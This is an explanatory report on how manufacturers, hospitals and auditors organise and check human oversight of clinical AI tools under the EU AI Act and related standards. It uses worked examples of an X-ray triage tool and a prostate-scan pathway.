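No harmonised standard yet sets out how a company can meet Article 14. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, began as part of prEN 18229-1, which originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2025). By March 2026, a separate part 3 covered transparency and human oversight (ISS, 2026). The draft that went out for comment in August covers only human oversight, and part 1 is now limited to logging.

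DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the German publication of the draft to 7 August and the end of the public enquiry to 7 October. No result seems to have appeared by early December. The next step could be quick. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that drafts for the AI Act may be published without a formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

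The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, covers much of what the X-ray company has had to work out for itself. Under the draft, the company would start from risk scenarios and determine how quickly a person has to react in each. Separate clauses cover overloaded overseers, reviewing who has been assigned to the work, and cases where no human could intervene in time. An implanted defibrillator would be such a case, because it has to give or withhold a shock within seconds.

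The draft then distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. An alert would help if the X-ray tool received an image it couldn't process. A missed collapse triggers no alert, so the company would have to rely on a radiologist reviewing every image. Other clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and the transition to a safe state.

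The draft could improve on present practice in two ways. It separates testing for automation bias from awareness of it, so a warning alone might no longer be enough. It also has a clause on the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and another on limits to residual risk, the risk that remains after all controls. Depending on their final wording, these clauses could stop a company from leaving a hospital to manage a danger that the company should have designed out. The draft also has clauses on training material for overseers and on the instructions for use.

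The draft is not specific to healthcare and is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It does not specify how many missed collapses the X-ray company should include in a test or how many images an hour a radiologist can read.

The international counterpart, the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, has a wider audience. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI for all types of organisation, so a hospital could use it as well as a manufacturer. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier document on keeping automated AI systems controllable. According to ISO/IEC, national standards bodies began a twelve-week vote on the draft on 24 November 2025, and the German public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026.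 As guidance, the draft contains no requirements that an auditor could assess an organisation against, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Whether the law should define who is qualified

In *Medicine, healthcare and the AI act*, the cardiologists Vardas, Marketou and Vardas (2025) object that the Act doesn't define what qualifications or training people need to oversee AI systems, particularly specialised medical ones. They call for specialised training, standardised certificates or detailed guidelines. The Act requires the hospital to appoint competent and trained overseers, but a short-staffed hospital could decide that whoever is on duty is competent.

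The usual reply is that qualifications have to vary with the task. The Act's high-risk rules cover medical devices, software that screens job applicants and software that sets insurance prices, and no single qualification would suit all of them. Even within medicine, a paramedic may be the right person to check an automated heart tracing in an ambulance, and a pathologist to check a tissue sample. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which uses pathology as its example, treats expertise in the field as a precondition for meaningful oversight. It therefore argues that institutions should maintain pathologists' skill in judging tissue as AI handles more of the samples. Kotter and colleagues likewise hold that overseers should be trained in the task the AI performs, and that the necessary qualifications depend on the use.

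Their statement partly defends the Act, but it also says that regulations should define the overseer's professional role for each application. This combination is reasonable, because a single qualification fixed in the Act would be wrong for most systems, but somebody has to set one for each kind of tool. The Act already does something similar for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border control, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. prEN 18229-3 has a clause on the competence of these reviewers, but no clause with such a title for the people who oversee other systems.

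The company does part of this job for the X-ray tool, since the MDR requires the instructions to state any special training or qualifications that users need. But the company has a commercial reason to set low requirements, because many small hospitals have no radiologist at night and would not buy a tool that requires one. A professional society has less interest in sales, but it does have an interest in reserving work for its members, and Kotter and colleagues write for a society of radiologists.

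A test with known errors could limit the influence of both interests. The company could name the qualifications of the people it tested, and the society could set a minimum for similar tools. A hospital that wants its emergency doctors to oversee the tool at night could then give them the same images at the same pace. If they catch as many of the tool's misses as the radiologists did, without dismissing more of its correct flags, that is better evidence of their competence than a certificate. The company would still have to change its instructions before the emergency doctors start, because the Act requires the hospital to follow them.

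## Organising oversight in the hospital

The hospital that buys the X-ray tool gets a specification of who may oversee it, how long a check takes and how to stop it. Someone at the hospital then has to find those people, schedule their hours and notice when the tool gets worse. Article 26 of the AI Act will make these tasks a legal duty from August 2028, if the revision of device law leaves the article in place.

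### What Article 26 requires

As Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues explain in *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, Article 26(2) requires a deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 also requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, although each member state decides how far it fines public bodies.

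Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. The governance committee that Dennstädt and colleagues recommend is good practice and not a legal requirement, as they point out. They go too far in telling hospitals to assess the impact on fundamental rights before every high-risk deployment. Article 27 requires this only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Most medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different provision, so the X-ray tool would normally be exempt from the assessment, but the annex does include emergency patient triage. A hospital that uses the tool to sort patients in its emergency department should ask a lawyer whether Article 27 applies.

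### An inventory, and a name beside each tool

The hospital needs to know which AI tools it has before it can assign overseers to them, so Dennstädt and colleagues begin with an inventory that includes AI inside electronic records and administrative software as well as obvious diagnostic products. The entry for the X-ray tool would list its intended purpose, the version in use, the X-ray machines connected to it, the people responsible for it and how to switch it off.

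A list of products can still omit most of what staff do with them. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool, built on a language model, that searches and summarises patient records. Staff ran 752 tasks on it 15,322 times, but only two of those tasks had completed central review for use across the whole organisation. The paper recommends letting staff write their own tasks, logging everything, and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it. This is sensible for a tool with hundreds of uses, since no committee could review them all first. But a task that staff have run only a few times can still harm a patient, so every task needs an author whom the hospital can contact.

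Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clear responsibility for buying, checking, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system. This can easily happen with the X-ray tool. The IT department installed it, radiology uses it, and the emergency department acts on its flags, so each may assume that another is monitoring its error rate. The hospital can assign these responsibilities in a short table.

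| Role | Who holds it for the X-ray tool | What this person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Medical director | Whether the hospital uses the tool, and how many radiologist hours it gets |
| Clinical owner | A senior radiologist who reads chest X-rays every week | Who may oversee the tool, when an update goes live, when a stopped tool restarts |
| Overseer | The radiologist on duty | What each report says, and whether to stop the tool |
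| Technical lead | The manager of the image archive | Whether images and results are arriving complete, and how the hospital stores the logs |
| Patient safety manager | The person who already handles device incidents | Whether an event goes to the company and the authorities |

The executive should be someone who controls the staffing budget. A chief information officer can buy the tool but usually can't give radiology the extra weekly session that the risk calculation depends on. The clinical owner should be someone who uses the tool, because a person who never sees its output will be the last to learn about a problem.

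*Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly divides oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the tool's behaviour over weeks or months, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Sterz and colleagues would call only the first of these oversight. Staffing matters more than the label, because a hospital that appoints a clinical owner to study monthly figures still needs a radiologist who can correct a report immediately.

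### Competence, authority and support

The company specifies which qualifications an overseer needs, and the test with known errors shows whether she can use them. The Act requires no certificate, according to Dennstädt and colleagues, but the hospital must be able to show her competence through training records and assessments.

American health systems have found that a tool's behaviour before launch is useful training material. According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, NYU Langone Health runs each new tool in the background for months, then shows its alerts to a small group of physicians, who check whether they are accurate and timely. Vanderbilt University Medical Center stations clinicians who already know a tool beside their colleagues on the day it goes live. At a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, three months in the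 background would cover 2,500. At the error rates in the company's example, the tool would miss about five of the roughly 50 collapsed lungs in those X-rays. Five misses are too few to measure anyone's catch rate, but they come from the hospital's own machines and patients, and radiologists will remember them better than examples from a manual.

An overseer's authority covers the patient's treatment as well as the tool. A trainee who spots a missed collapse at night needs to be able to get the patient treated without first persuading a senior colleague at home. In Dennstädt and colleagues' hypothetical breast cancer system, a panel of specialists must discuss the AI's reasons whenever its advice differs from the panel's initial view. This gives the overseers a regular chance to disagree, but it does not catch mistakes that the panel and the AI both make.

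"Support" is the vaguest word in Article 26(2). *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for responding to errors or uncertainty when using AI. They also wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but they suggest what support would consist of. The radiologist needs a colleague who can take over her list while she deals with a suspected fault, a phone number that someone answers at night, and a written assurance that nobody will discipline her for stopping the tool in good faith.

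### How many hours it takes

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians receive too many outputs or lack the time to question them. Nobody has established how much time is enough, so the hospital has to work it out.

If a proper check adds one minute to each chest X-ray, checking 10,000 images a year takes about 167 extra hours. A manager might offer to fund the extra minute only for flagged images. With 180 correct flags and about 390 false ones, this would take less than ten hours, but it would not help the 20 patients whose collapsed lungs the tool missed, because their images were not flagged.

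If the extra minute raised the catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent, the radiologists would find six more of those patients a year, and each additional patient found would take about 28 extra hours of reading. These figures are invented, and the real gain from an extra minute could be much smaller. The medical director should ask for the hospital's own figure before deciding. The hospital can measure it in the test with known errors by having some radiologists read at the old pace and some at the new.

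Reading is the largest item, but there are others. The table assumes ten radiologists and the 72 seconds per image in the company's specification.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking images | One extra minute on each of 10,000 | 167 |
| Practice images | 40 for each radiologist | 8 |
| Test with known errors | Four hours for each radiologist | 40 |
| Planted errors in everyday work | One a month for each radiologist | 2 |
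| Second reading of unflagged images | A random 50 a month | 12 |
| Clinical owner's work | Four hours a month | 48 |
| Total | | 277 |

This is about a sixth of a full-time post for a radiologist who works 1,600 hours a year. The hospital should compare it with whatever time the tool saves. If the supplier promised that radiologists would read faster with the tool, the hospital must decide whether to plan for that saving or for the extra minute, since they can't both happen.

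The hours for oversight also have to be on the rota. If the clinical owner does her four hours a month in the evening because her clinics are full, the work will stop when she gets tired of it or leaves.

### Who can switch the tool off

*From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask suppliers and health systems for a documented process for disabling a tool. The process should let staff stop the tool easily but restart it only slowly. The company's specification already lets the radiologist on duty stop the X-ray tool without asking anyone. Only the clinical owner should be able to restart it, after she has seen an explanation of the fault and a set of old images that the tool now handles correctly.

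Dennstädt and colleagues give the power to disable their breast cancer system to a designated clinical lead. That works for a panel that meets in the daytime, but the X-ray tool runs all night, and its clinical owner may be asleep or on holiday. If everyone can switch the tool off, somebody may do so too readily. An unnecessary stop puts the images back in order of arrival for a few hours, which delays some patients with a collapsed lung. This delay matters, but the hospital can measure it from the logs and discuss it with the person concerned, which it can't do for a fault that nobody felt entitled to act on.

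The hospital should also define in advance some events that stop the tool without anyone having to decide, such as results attached to the wrong patient or a new X-ray machine that is not on the company's list. It should practise stopping the tool once or twice a year. A practice run would reveal problems such as an off switch in an administrator's menu that the night staff can't open.

### Monitoring after launch

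*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so the finding is hard to check, and its headline goes further than the finding supports. A hospital may have a mechanism that the study doesn't mention. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments and all had reported fully, as many as one deployment in five could have such a mechanism and the sample might still contain none.

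Other evidence suggests that monitoring is patchy rather than absent. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1 per cent of American hospitals monitored AI after putting it into use in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for drops in performance. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a tool built into a hospital's record system. Staff combine clinicians' live feedback on the tool with technical monitoring, controlled experiments and cost tracking. The paper argues that quality monitoring can't wait for later audits or depend on users' complaints alone. It also says that working examples of this approach are rare, which fits the survey.

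*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist for National Health Service (NHS) providers to two AI deployments. Purchasing and data protection were relatively complete at launch, but staff readiness, local testing, and the rules for monitoring and stopping the tool were less so. Escalation routes for disagreements between clinicians and the AI were often unclear. The study is only suggestive, because it covers two deployments and did not check whether different assessors would give the same scores. The pattern is plausible, though, since a contract can't go ahead without the purchasing and data protection forms, but a tool can run without a rule for stopping it.

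For the X-ray tool, the clinical owner would ideally monitor missed collapses, but these are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. The tool misses 20 a year, or fewer than two a month, so if the rate doubled, it could take about half a year to distinguish the increase from chance. A change would show up sooner in the number of flags. The tool produces about 48 a month, and chance alone would keep that number between roughly 34 and 62 in 19 months out of 20. A month with 80 flags, or with 15, shows that something has changed, but the owner then has to look at images to find out whether the tool is missing more patients.

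The tool's owner also needs to know how much its performance normally fluctuates. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model that averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. An alarm set at 0.68 would have gone off even though the average was steady, and after two or three such alarms the owner's colleagues would have started ignoring them.

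*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on clinicians who work with language models, proposes that hospitals track how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case, a measure closer to the purpose of oversight. If that share rises, the two have become less useful as checks on each other, even if each is as accurate as before. The X-ray department could calculate it from collapsed lungs found on later CT scans, by checking whether the tool had flagged the earlier image and what the radiologist had written. A hospital of this size would need several years to collect enough cases, which is a good reason to share the figures with other hospitals.

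### The prostate scans that no radiologist reads

Monitoring matters most where nobody reviews each output, as with the scans that the software rules out in Shojaei and colleagues' prostate case. Much of their analysis concerns the hospital's daily duties, but it is a legal and clinical argument, and nobody measured how well the arrangements work.

Shojaei and colleagues reject the idea that an expert should review every scan, since this would remove the reason for having the software. They also doubt that clinicians' vigilance can be the main safeguard, because attention wears down under pressure and routine. They would spread the work over people who already handle the patient:

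- The staff who operate the scanner check image quality and send poor or incomplete scans to a radiologist, whatever the software's result.
- Radiologists read the uncertain and suspicious scans, and a random sample of those the software has ruled out.
- Urologists and pathologists report back when an examination or a tissue sample contradicts a negative result.

Escalation also has to work after the software has given its result. Suppose the software rules out cancer and a urologist then feels a hard lump. He sends the scan to a radiologist, and the hospital records the software's original result, his decision and his reason. Shojaei and colleagues suggest a few fixed fields in the radiology system, so that recording this takes seconds. The log should also hold the software version and the scanner settings, so that staff can see if several missed cancers came from one scanner after one update.

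When several patients whom the software ruled out prove to have cancer, the hospital should treat the cluster as a suspected serious incident and report it. Staff should keep the scans and outputs and should not make local repairs during the investigation, but they may still have to protect later patients. Shojaei and colleagues give the example of software that starts to miss more cancers under a particular scanner setting. The hospital may then need to disable the rule-out pathway for scans made with that setting and send them to radiologists until the manufacturer has corrected the software.

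Random sampling is the weakest part of the plan at a single hospital. If the 12.5 per cent saving in workload means that one scan in eight skips the radiologist, a hospital with 1,000 prostate scans a year has 125 ruled-out scans, and a sample of a tenth contains 12 or 13. If the software misses a significant cancer in one ruled-out scan in every hundred, a year's sample has only about a 12 per cent chance of including a miss. To be 95 per cent sure of including one, radiologists would have to read about 300 ruled-out scans, more than the hospital produces in two years. The sample would quickly reveal a gross failure, such as a scanner fault that makes the software classify every scan as normal, but it can't show that the software is as safe as the manufacturer states.

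*Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends targeted checks instead of a fixed share, with triggers such as a rare or unusual case or results that change between runs. Targeting would probably find more errors for the same effort. But triggers only find the kinds of error someone anticipated, and the software was by definition confident about every scan it ruled out. A hospital should use both targeted checks and a random sample, and keep the random sample even when it finds no errors for a year.

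Disabling the pathway also requires spare staff. At the hospital with 1,000 scans, radiologists read 875 with the pathway on and 1,000 with it off, an increase of 14 per cent. If the hospital has used the saving to cut radiologists' hours, it can't keep the pathway off for long. The accountable executive should agree in advance who would read the extra scans.

### The schemes that describe this work

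Several standards and certificates cover a hospital's use of software. They differ in legal force and in what they ask about competence.

| Scheme | Binding on a hospital? | What it asks about competence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, in the EU from August 2028 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| DCB0160, clinical risk management | Yes, for the NHS in England | A clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management |
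| IEC 80001-1, connected devices and health software | No | Management provides qualified people for risk management |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | No | The hospital defines the competence that AI work needs, makes sure staff have it and keeps evidence |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | A leader with technology expertise, and training for each role |

IEC 80001-1 covers what happens when a hospital connects devices and software to its network, but contains little about the radiologist. Under the standard, the hospital would have to consider, for example, what happens to the reading list if the link to the X-ray tool fails during the night.

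DCB0160 comes closest to creating a dedicated post, the clinical safety officer. It applies to any health IT system, so it covered AI tools before there were rules specific to them. The hospital must keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, and the officer reviews both before the system goes live. The officer must be a registered clinician, and is therefore professionally accountable for judging that a tool is safe to use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives clinical safety officers the job of watching for a decline in the AI's performance, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. This is a good division, but the officer often covers dozens of systems, and DCB0160 doesn't specify how many hours the role requires. NHS England has been reviewing DCB0160 together with DCB0129, its counterpart for manufacturers, so a hospital should check which version is in force.

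The Joint Commission is a non-profit body that accredits most American health systems, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an association of healthcare organisations and technology companies. CHAI announced their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, in September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Its seven elements include governance, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, and training. The guidance calls for a designated leader with technology expertise, "ideally in AI if available", and regular reports to the hospital's board. It also recommends that hospitals check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones.

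The guidance sets a lower standard for competence than Article 26. Hospitals should define and document how users will be trained for their role, but the guidance does not require them to check what the users learned. None of its seven elements covers a clinician's power to override or stop a tool, so a hospital could follow the guidance closely without defining the radiologist's authority.

The voluntary certification based on this work opened in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it covers organisations, not individual products, and that applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation. CHAI published playbooks with baseline controls a few days earlier.

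Two other American schemes are also voluntary. ANSI/HSI 2800:2025 is a national standard that binds a hospital only if a law or contract adopts it. The accreditation body URAC planned to launch an accreditation for healthcare AI in the third quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification*.

A European hospital that already has a quality management system gains most from using Article 26 as its list of duties and adopting the clinical safety officer role from DCB0160. ISO/IEC 42001 would add a structure for managing many AI tools at once, which may be worth the effort for a university hospital that uses fifty.

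### The first certified health system

In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, a network of 18 hospitals in New Jersey, became the first to earn the Joint Commission's certificate. Its announcement (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026) lists six domains that the Joint Commission evaluated: governance, privacy, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, transparency towards patients, and staff training.

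TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* describes the visit through an interview with Joel Klein, the network's chief digital and information officer. The Joint Commission chose which people to speak to and which tools on the inventory to assess. It examined how the network evaluated, ranked and scored its tools for risk. It also looked at data protection. The network forbids suppliers to use patient data for their own benefit unless they can show how this would improve its patients' care. The network received the certificate within three weeks.

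Letting the surveyor pick the people and tools is a strength, because the network couldn't present only its best department. The process also tested whether the inventory existed and whether staff could explain it. Neither account mentions anyone measuring how often clinicians caught a tool's errors, and both come from the network itself, which has an interest in a favourable account.

Klein also suggests scoring clinicians' concerns about a tool as 0 for none, 2 for moderate and 3 for serious, then adding up the scores. This is quick, but the total can hide a serious concern. If a radiologist's only concern about an X-ray tool is a serious one, that missed images wait at the bottom of the list, the tool scores 3. A scheduling program with two moderate annoyances scores 4 and looks riskier. A hospital that uses such a score should do a full review whenever any answer is a 3.

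### Hospitals that cannot afford it

All this assumes a hospital with a medical director who has time for AI, a technical lead and ten radiologists, but many hospitals have none of these. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the Act, and many worried about the cost.

Part of the objection is that oversight takes more time per image at a small hospital. Under the same assumptions as before, a hospital with three radiologists and 2,000 chest X-rays a year spends 33 hours on the extra minute instead of 167, but the clinical owner still needs 48 hours and the monthly sample still takes 12. The total is about 108 hours, or more than three minutes per image, compared with less than two at the larger hospital. The small hospital also gets worse information, because the tool misses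 only about four collapsed lungs there a year. The X-ray tool may be one of ten that the hospital has to oversee.

Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI says that hospitals don't need a separate team for AI governance and should use their existing quality and safety structures where possible. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the Joint Commission's certification is open to critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals in the US. Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that they had designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Shojaei and colleagues likewise advise radiology departments to extend their existing routines for medical devices. This reduces meetings and paperwork but doesn't increase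 the number of radiologist hours available.

Sharing oversight between hospitals helps more. Five hospitals with 2,000 images each could appoint one clinical owner, run one test with known errors and pool their results. The pooled results would include 20 misses a year, as many as at a large hospital. The hospitals would need to use the same version of the tool, and the owner should still check each site's results separately, because one old X-ray machine could cause most of the errors. In England, small organisations can also share a clinical safety officer.

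A third remedy is to have the supplier monitor the tool, which the American guidance allows if the contract provides for it. The supplier sees data from many hospitals and will notice a general decline in performance long before any one of them does. However, it has an interest in good figures and doesn't know what later happened to the patients. A small hospital that accepts the offer should therefore keep a modest check of its own, such as comparing every collapsed lung found on CT with the tool's result for the earlier X-ray. This check takes an afternoon if there are four or five misses a year.

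Hospitals can share a clinical owner and monitoring, but each still needs someone with the authority and time to read images the night they are taken. A hospital with no radiologist at night gains nothing from a tool that moves an X-ray to the top of a list nobody is reading. It may gain a great deal if a radiologist elsewhere in the network reads the list remotely. The agreement between the hospitals should then cover her hours, her right to phone the ward and her access to the tool's off switch. If the network can't provide a radiologist, the hospital should not run the tool at night, even if it is useful by day.

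## Auditing responsibility and competence

The X-ray company and the hospital can both set out sound roles and tests in their procedures but fail to follow them. Outside auditors, inspectors and accreditation surveyors are meant to catch this. MDSAP, the audit programme shared by regulators in five countries, publishes its instructions to auditors in full, so anyone can see what auditors are told to ask and what the instructions omit.

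An auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised audits the whole quality management system at the start, parts of it in each of the next two years, and then the whole system again. According to its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* page, the FDA may accept the report in place of its own routine inspection. The EU only observes the programme. Notified bodies do not accept MDSAP reports, according to Chen's (2026) guide for manufacturers, *MDSAP in 2026*, so the X-ray company would still need a separate European audit.

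### What the auditor asks management

The FDA's *MDSAP Audit Approach* (2024) divides the management part of the audit into eleven tasks. The last column of the table applies them to the X-ray company.

| Task | What the auditor looks at | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Quality manual, plans for changing the system | Whether anyone planned for monthly updates of a model |
| 2. Management representative | Written appointment, an interview, signs of authority such as power to put a product on hold | Whether the head of quality has ever held an update |
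| 3. Policy and objectives | Examples of measurable objectives and their status | How many missed collapses the company investigated within two working days |
| 4. Structure, authority, resources | Organisation chart, recent requests for resources and their outcome | That the chief executive refused two extra people |
| 5. Outsourcing | List of critical suppliers | Whether the image-labelling firm is on it |
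| 6. Competence and training | Required competences, training records | Whether labellers started work before their training |
| 7. Risk management | Policy on acceptable risk, decisions that depart from it | Who accepted a version with too many false flags |
| 8. Documents and records | Current and obsolete versions | Which instructions the labellers followed two years ago |
| 9. Management review | Dates, results, follow-up | Whether the directors discussed a fall in dismissed flags |
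| 10. Permission to sell | Controls on which devices go to which country | Whether a hospital could receive an unapproved version |
| 11. Top management's commitment | Evidence from the whole audit | Whether the directors act on what staff tell them |

Task 4 contains the most revealing question, because a refused request shows what the chief executive did when safety work cost money. An organisation chart shows only who is supposed to have authority. However, the management representative chooses the examples, and a loyal one will remember the requests that were granted. The auditor would do better to ask for every request from the past year.

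Auditors may sample records statistically, but the preferred method in their instructions is to follow a trail from one finding to the next. Suppose the company took seven weeks to investigate a hospital's complaint about a missed collapse. The auditor asks who handled it, reads his training file, and learns that he was working alone because the company had refused to replace a colleague. The delay is now evidence about competence, resources and the chief executive. A random sample of training files would probably have missed this. But a trail has to start from something on record, so it can't lead to complaints nobody wrote down.

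Lewandowski-Walker's training course for auditors, *MDSAP*, explains that the audit begins and ends with management. The auditor doesn't repeat the management tasks at the end, but only then has enough evidence to judge whether management's commitment is real. The chapters on improvement, design, production and purchasing each end with a task on top management's commitment to that work, and Task 11 draws on all of them. The instructions set no score or threshold for the final judgement, so two auditors could see the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

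None of the eleven tasks covers the clinicians who use the product, but the design chapter includes a task on whether testing has confirmed that the risk controls work. If the company's risk file lists the radiologist's reading as a control, the auditor can ask under that task for the measured rate at which radiologists catch the product's errors.

These tasks come from the 2024 edition. NSF reports that the February 2026 revision removes references to the FDA's old quality regulation but keeps specific American requirements, such as those on complaints and design. Chen adds that auditors now also check predetermined change control plans, which set the limits within which a company may update an AI model. At the X-ray company, an auditor could pick one retrained version and check that it stayed within the limits and that the company ran every promised test. Chen's guide is unofficial and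 lists only four management tasks, so the company should confirm such details in the regulators' own text.

### FDA inspections since February 2026

A company outside MDSAP can expect to be inspected by the FDA itself. Until 2 February 2026, FDA inspectors followed the Quality System Inspection Technique, which matched the old regulation. The FDA then replaced that technique with a risk-based process, which it describes in its staff manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026).

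Hogan Lovells' *FDA updates compliance program inspection manual for the QMSR age* lists the six areas that inspectors now cover: change control, design, management oversight, measurement and improvement, purchasing, and production. They also check four other sets of rules, including those on reporting injuries and malfunctions. According to the FDA, in every type of inspection except the baseline one, the inspector identifies risks that could harm patients or users and selects at least one element from each area. The inspector therefore always examines management oversight, but perhaps only one element of it. An inspector who starts from the risk of a missed pneumothorax should soon find the radiologist's reading in the risk file, and can ask how the company knows that the reading works.

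*QMSR Is Live, QSIT Is Gone*, from the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that the FDA has also dropped its policy against reading internal audits, supplier audits and management review records. The old policy was meant to keep companies candid with themselves, and some may now write blander minutes or hold the real discussion elsewhere. But inspectors can now also read why a chief executive overruled a decision to block a release, if the company recorded the reasons as it should. The change is probably an improvement, because even bland minutes are informative when inspectors can compare them with a long list of complaints.

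Problems with corrective action and complaint handling have long been the most common findings in the FDA's annual counts from device company inspections, with training further down the list. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not seem to have published a count under the new process. The first count will be hard to compare with those from earlier years because the FDA's financial year began in October 2025, four months before the rules changed.

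### How auditors grade what they find

MDSAP auditors give each nonconformity, meaning a requirement that the company has failed to meet, a grade from 1 to 5. The scheme comes from GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), which a group of regulators and industry representatives wrote. The FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) adapts it to MDSAP. In the adapted version,

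grade = q + r + a + d, with a maximum of 5.

Here q is 3 if the clause directly affects the device's safety and performance and 1 if it affects them indirectly. The auditor adds one point (r) if the finding repeats a recent one, another (a) if the company neither documented nor carried out a required procedure, and another (d) if faulty devices reached the market.

Clauses 4.1 to 6.3 of ISO 13485, which include management responsibility and staff competence, count as indirect, with one exception, because they make the other processes possible. Design, purchasing, production and complaints count as direct. Chen reports that under the 2026 revision, findings still start at grade 1 for indirect clauses and grade 3 for direct ones. A finding on management or competence therefore cannot exceed grade 4, even if all three extra points apply. According to Chen, a grade 5 finding obliges the auditing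 organisation to alert the regulators within five days.

Suppose an auditor finds that a new complaints reviewer at the X-ray company has handled 60 complaints, although nobody tested whether he can recognise one that the company must report to the authorities. The company's own procedure requires that test. The grade for this lapse depends on what else the auditor finds.

| Further finding | Clause | Calculation | Grade |
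|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2, competence | 1 | 1 |
| The same fault at last year's audit | 6.2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| The same fault last year, and neither a procedure nor any training | 6.2 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| He closed a complaint about a missed collapse that the company should have reported | 8.2.3, reporting to authorities | 3 | 3 |
| The same, after a similar failure to report last year | 8.2.3 | 3 + 1 | 4 |

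The third row closely follows one of GHTF's worked examples. In 2012 the lack of a written procedure was enough for the extra point, but the 2021 version also requires a failure to do the work.

The reviewer may be equally unprepared in the first and fourth rows, but the grade is higher in the fourth because his lack of preparation has already had consequences and the auditor has found them. This is defensible because gaps in training files are common and often harmless, and regulators would have trouble picking out the serious cases if each gap started at 3. Auditors must also use a direct clause when a fault breaks several requirements and could affect safety. An auditor who takes this instruction seriously will read some of the 60 complaints before giving a grade of 1.

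Which clause the auditor cites matters even more for human oversight. If the company has no evidence that radiologists catch the tool's misses, an auditor could treat this as a small gap in training. But if the risk file relies on radiologists to catch those misses, the company has sold a product without validating part of its design. GHTF gives a 4 to a company that shipped a device to five customers with no evidence of design validation. An auditor could defend the same grade for an X-ray tool used in forty hospitals when no one has tested how often radiologists catch its misses.

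Neither version of the scheme adds up the grades, and each regulator decides what to do with them. A regulator could learn more about a company from ten separate grade 1 findings on competence than from a single grade 3, but only if someone reads the ten together.

### The competence of the auditors

Auditors who ask for the catch rate must also be able to understand it. IMDRF's *Competence and Training Requirements for Auditing Organizations* (2021) specifies that MDSAP auditors should have a degree or diploma in medicine, science or engineering. Lead auditors need four years of relevant work, though an advanced degree can replace up to three of them. Before working independently, an auditor normally completes 80 hours of training, half of it on quality management systems, and then takes part in at least 20 days of audits within a year while a lead auditor observes. After that, auditors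 must do at least six audits a year, and someone must observe them at work every three years.

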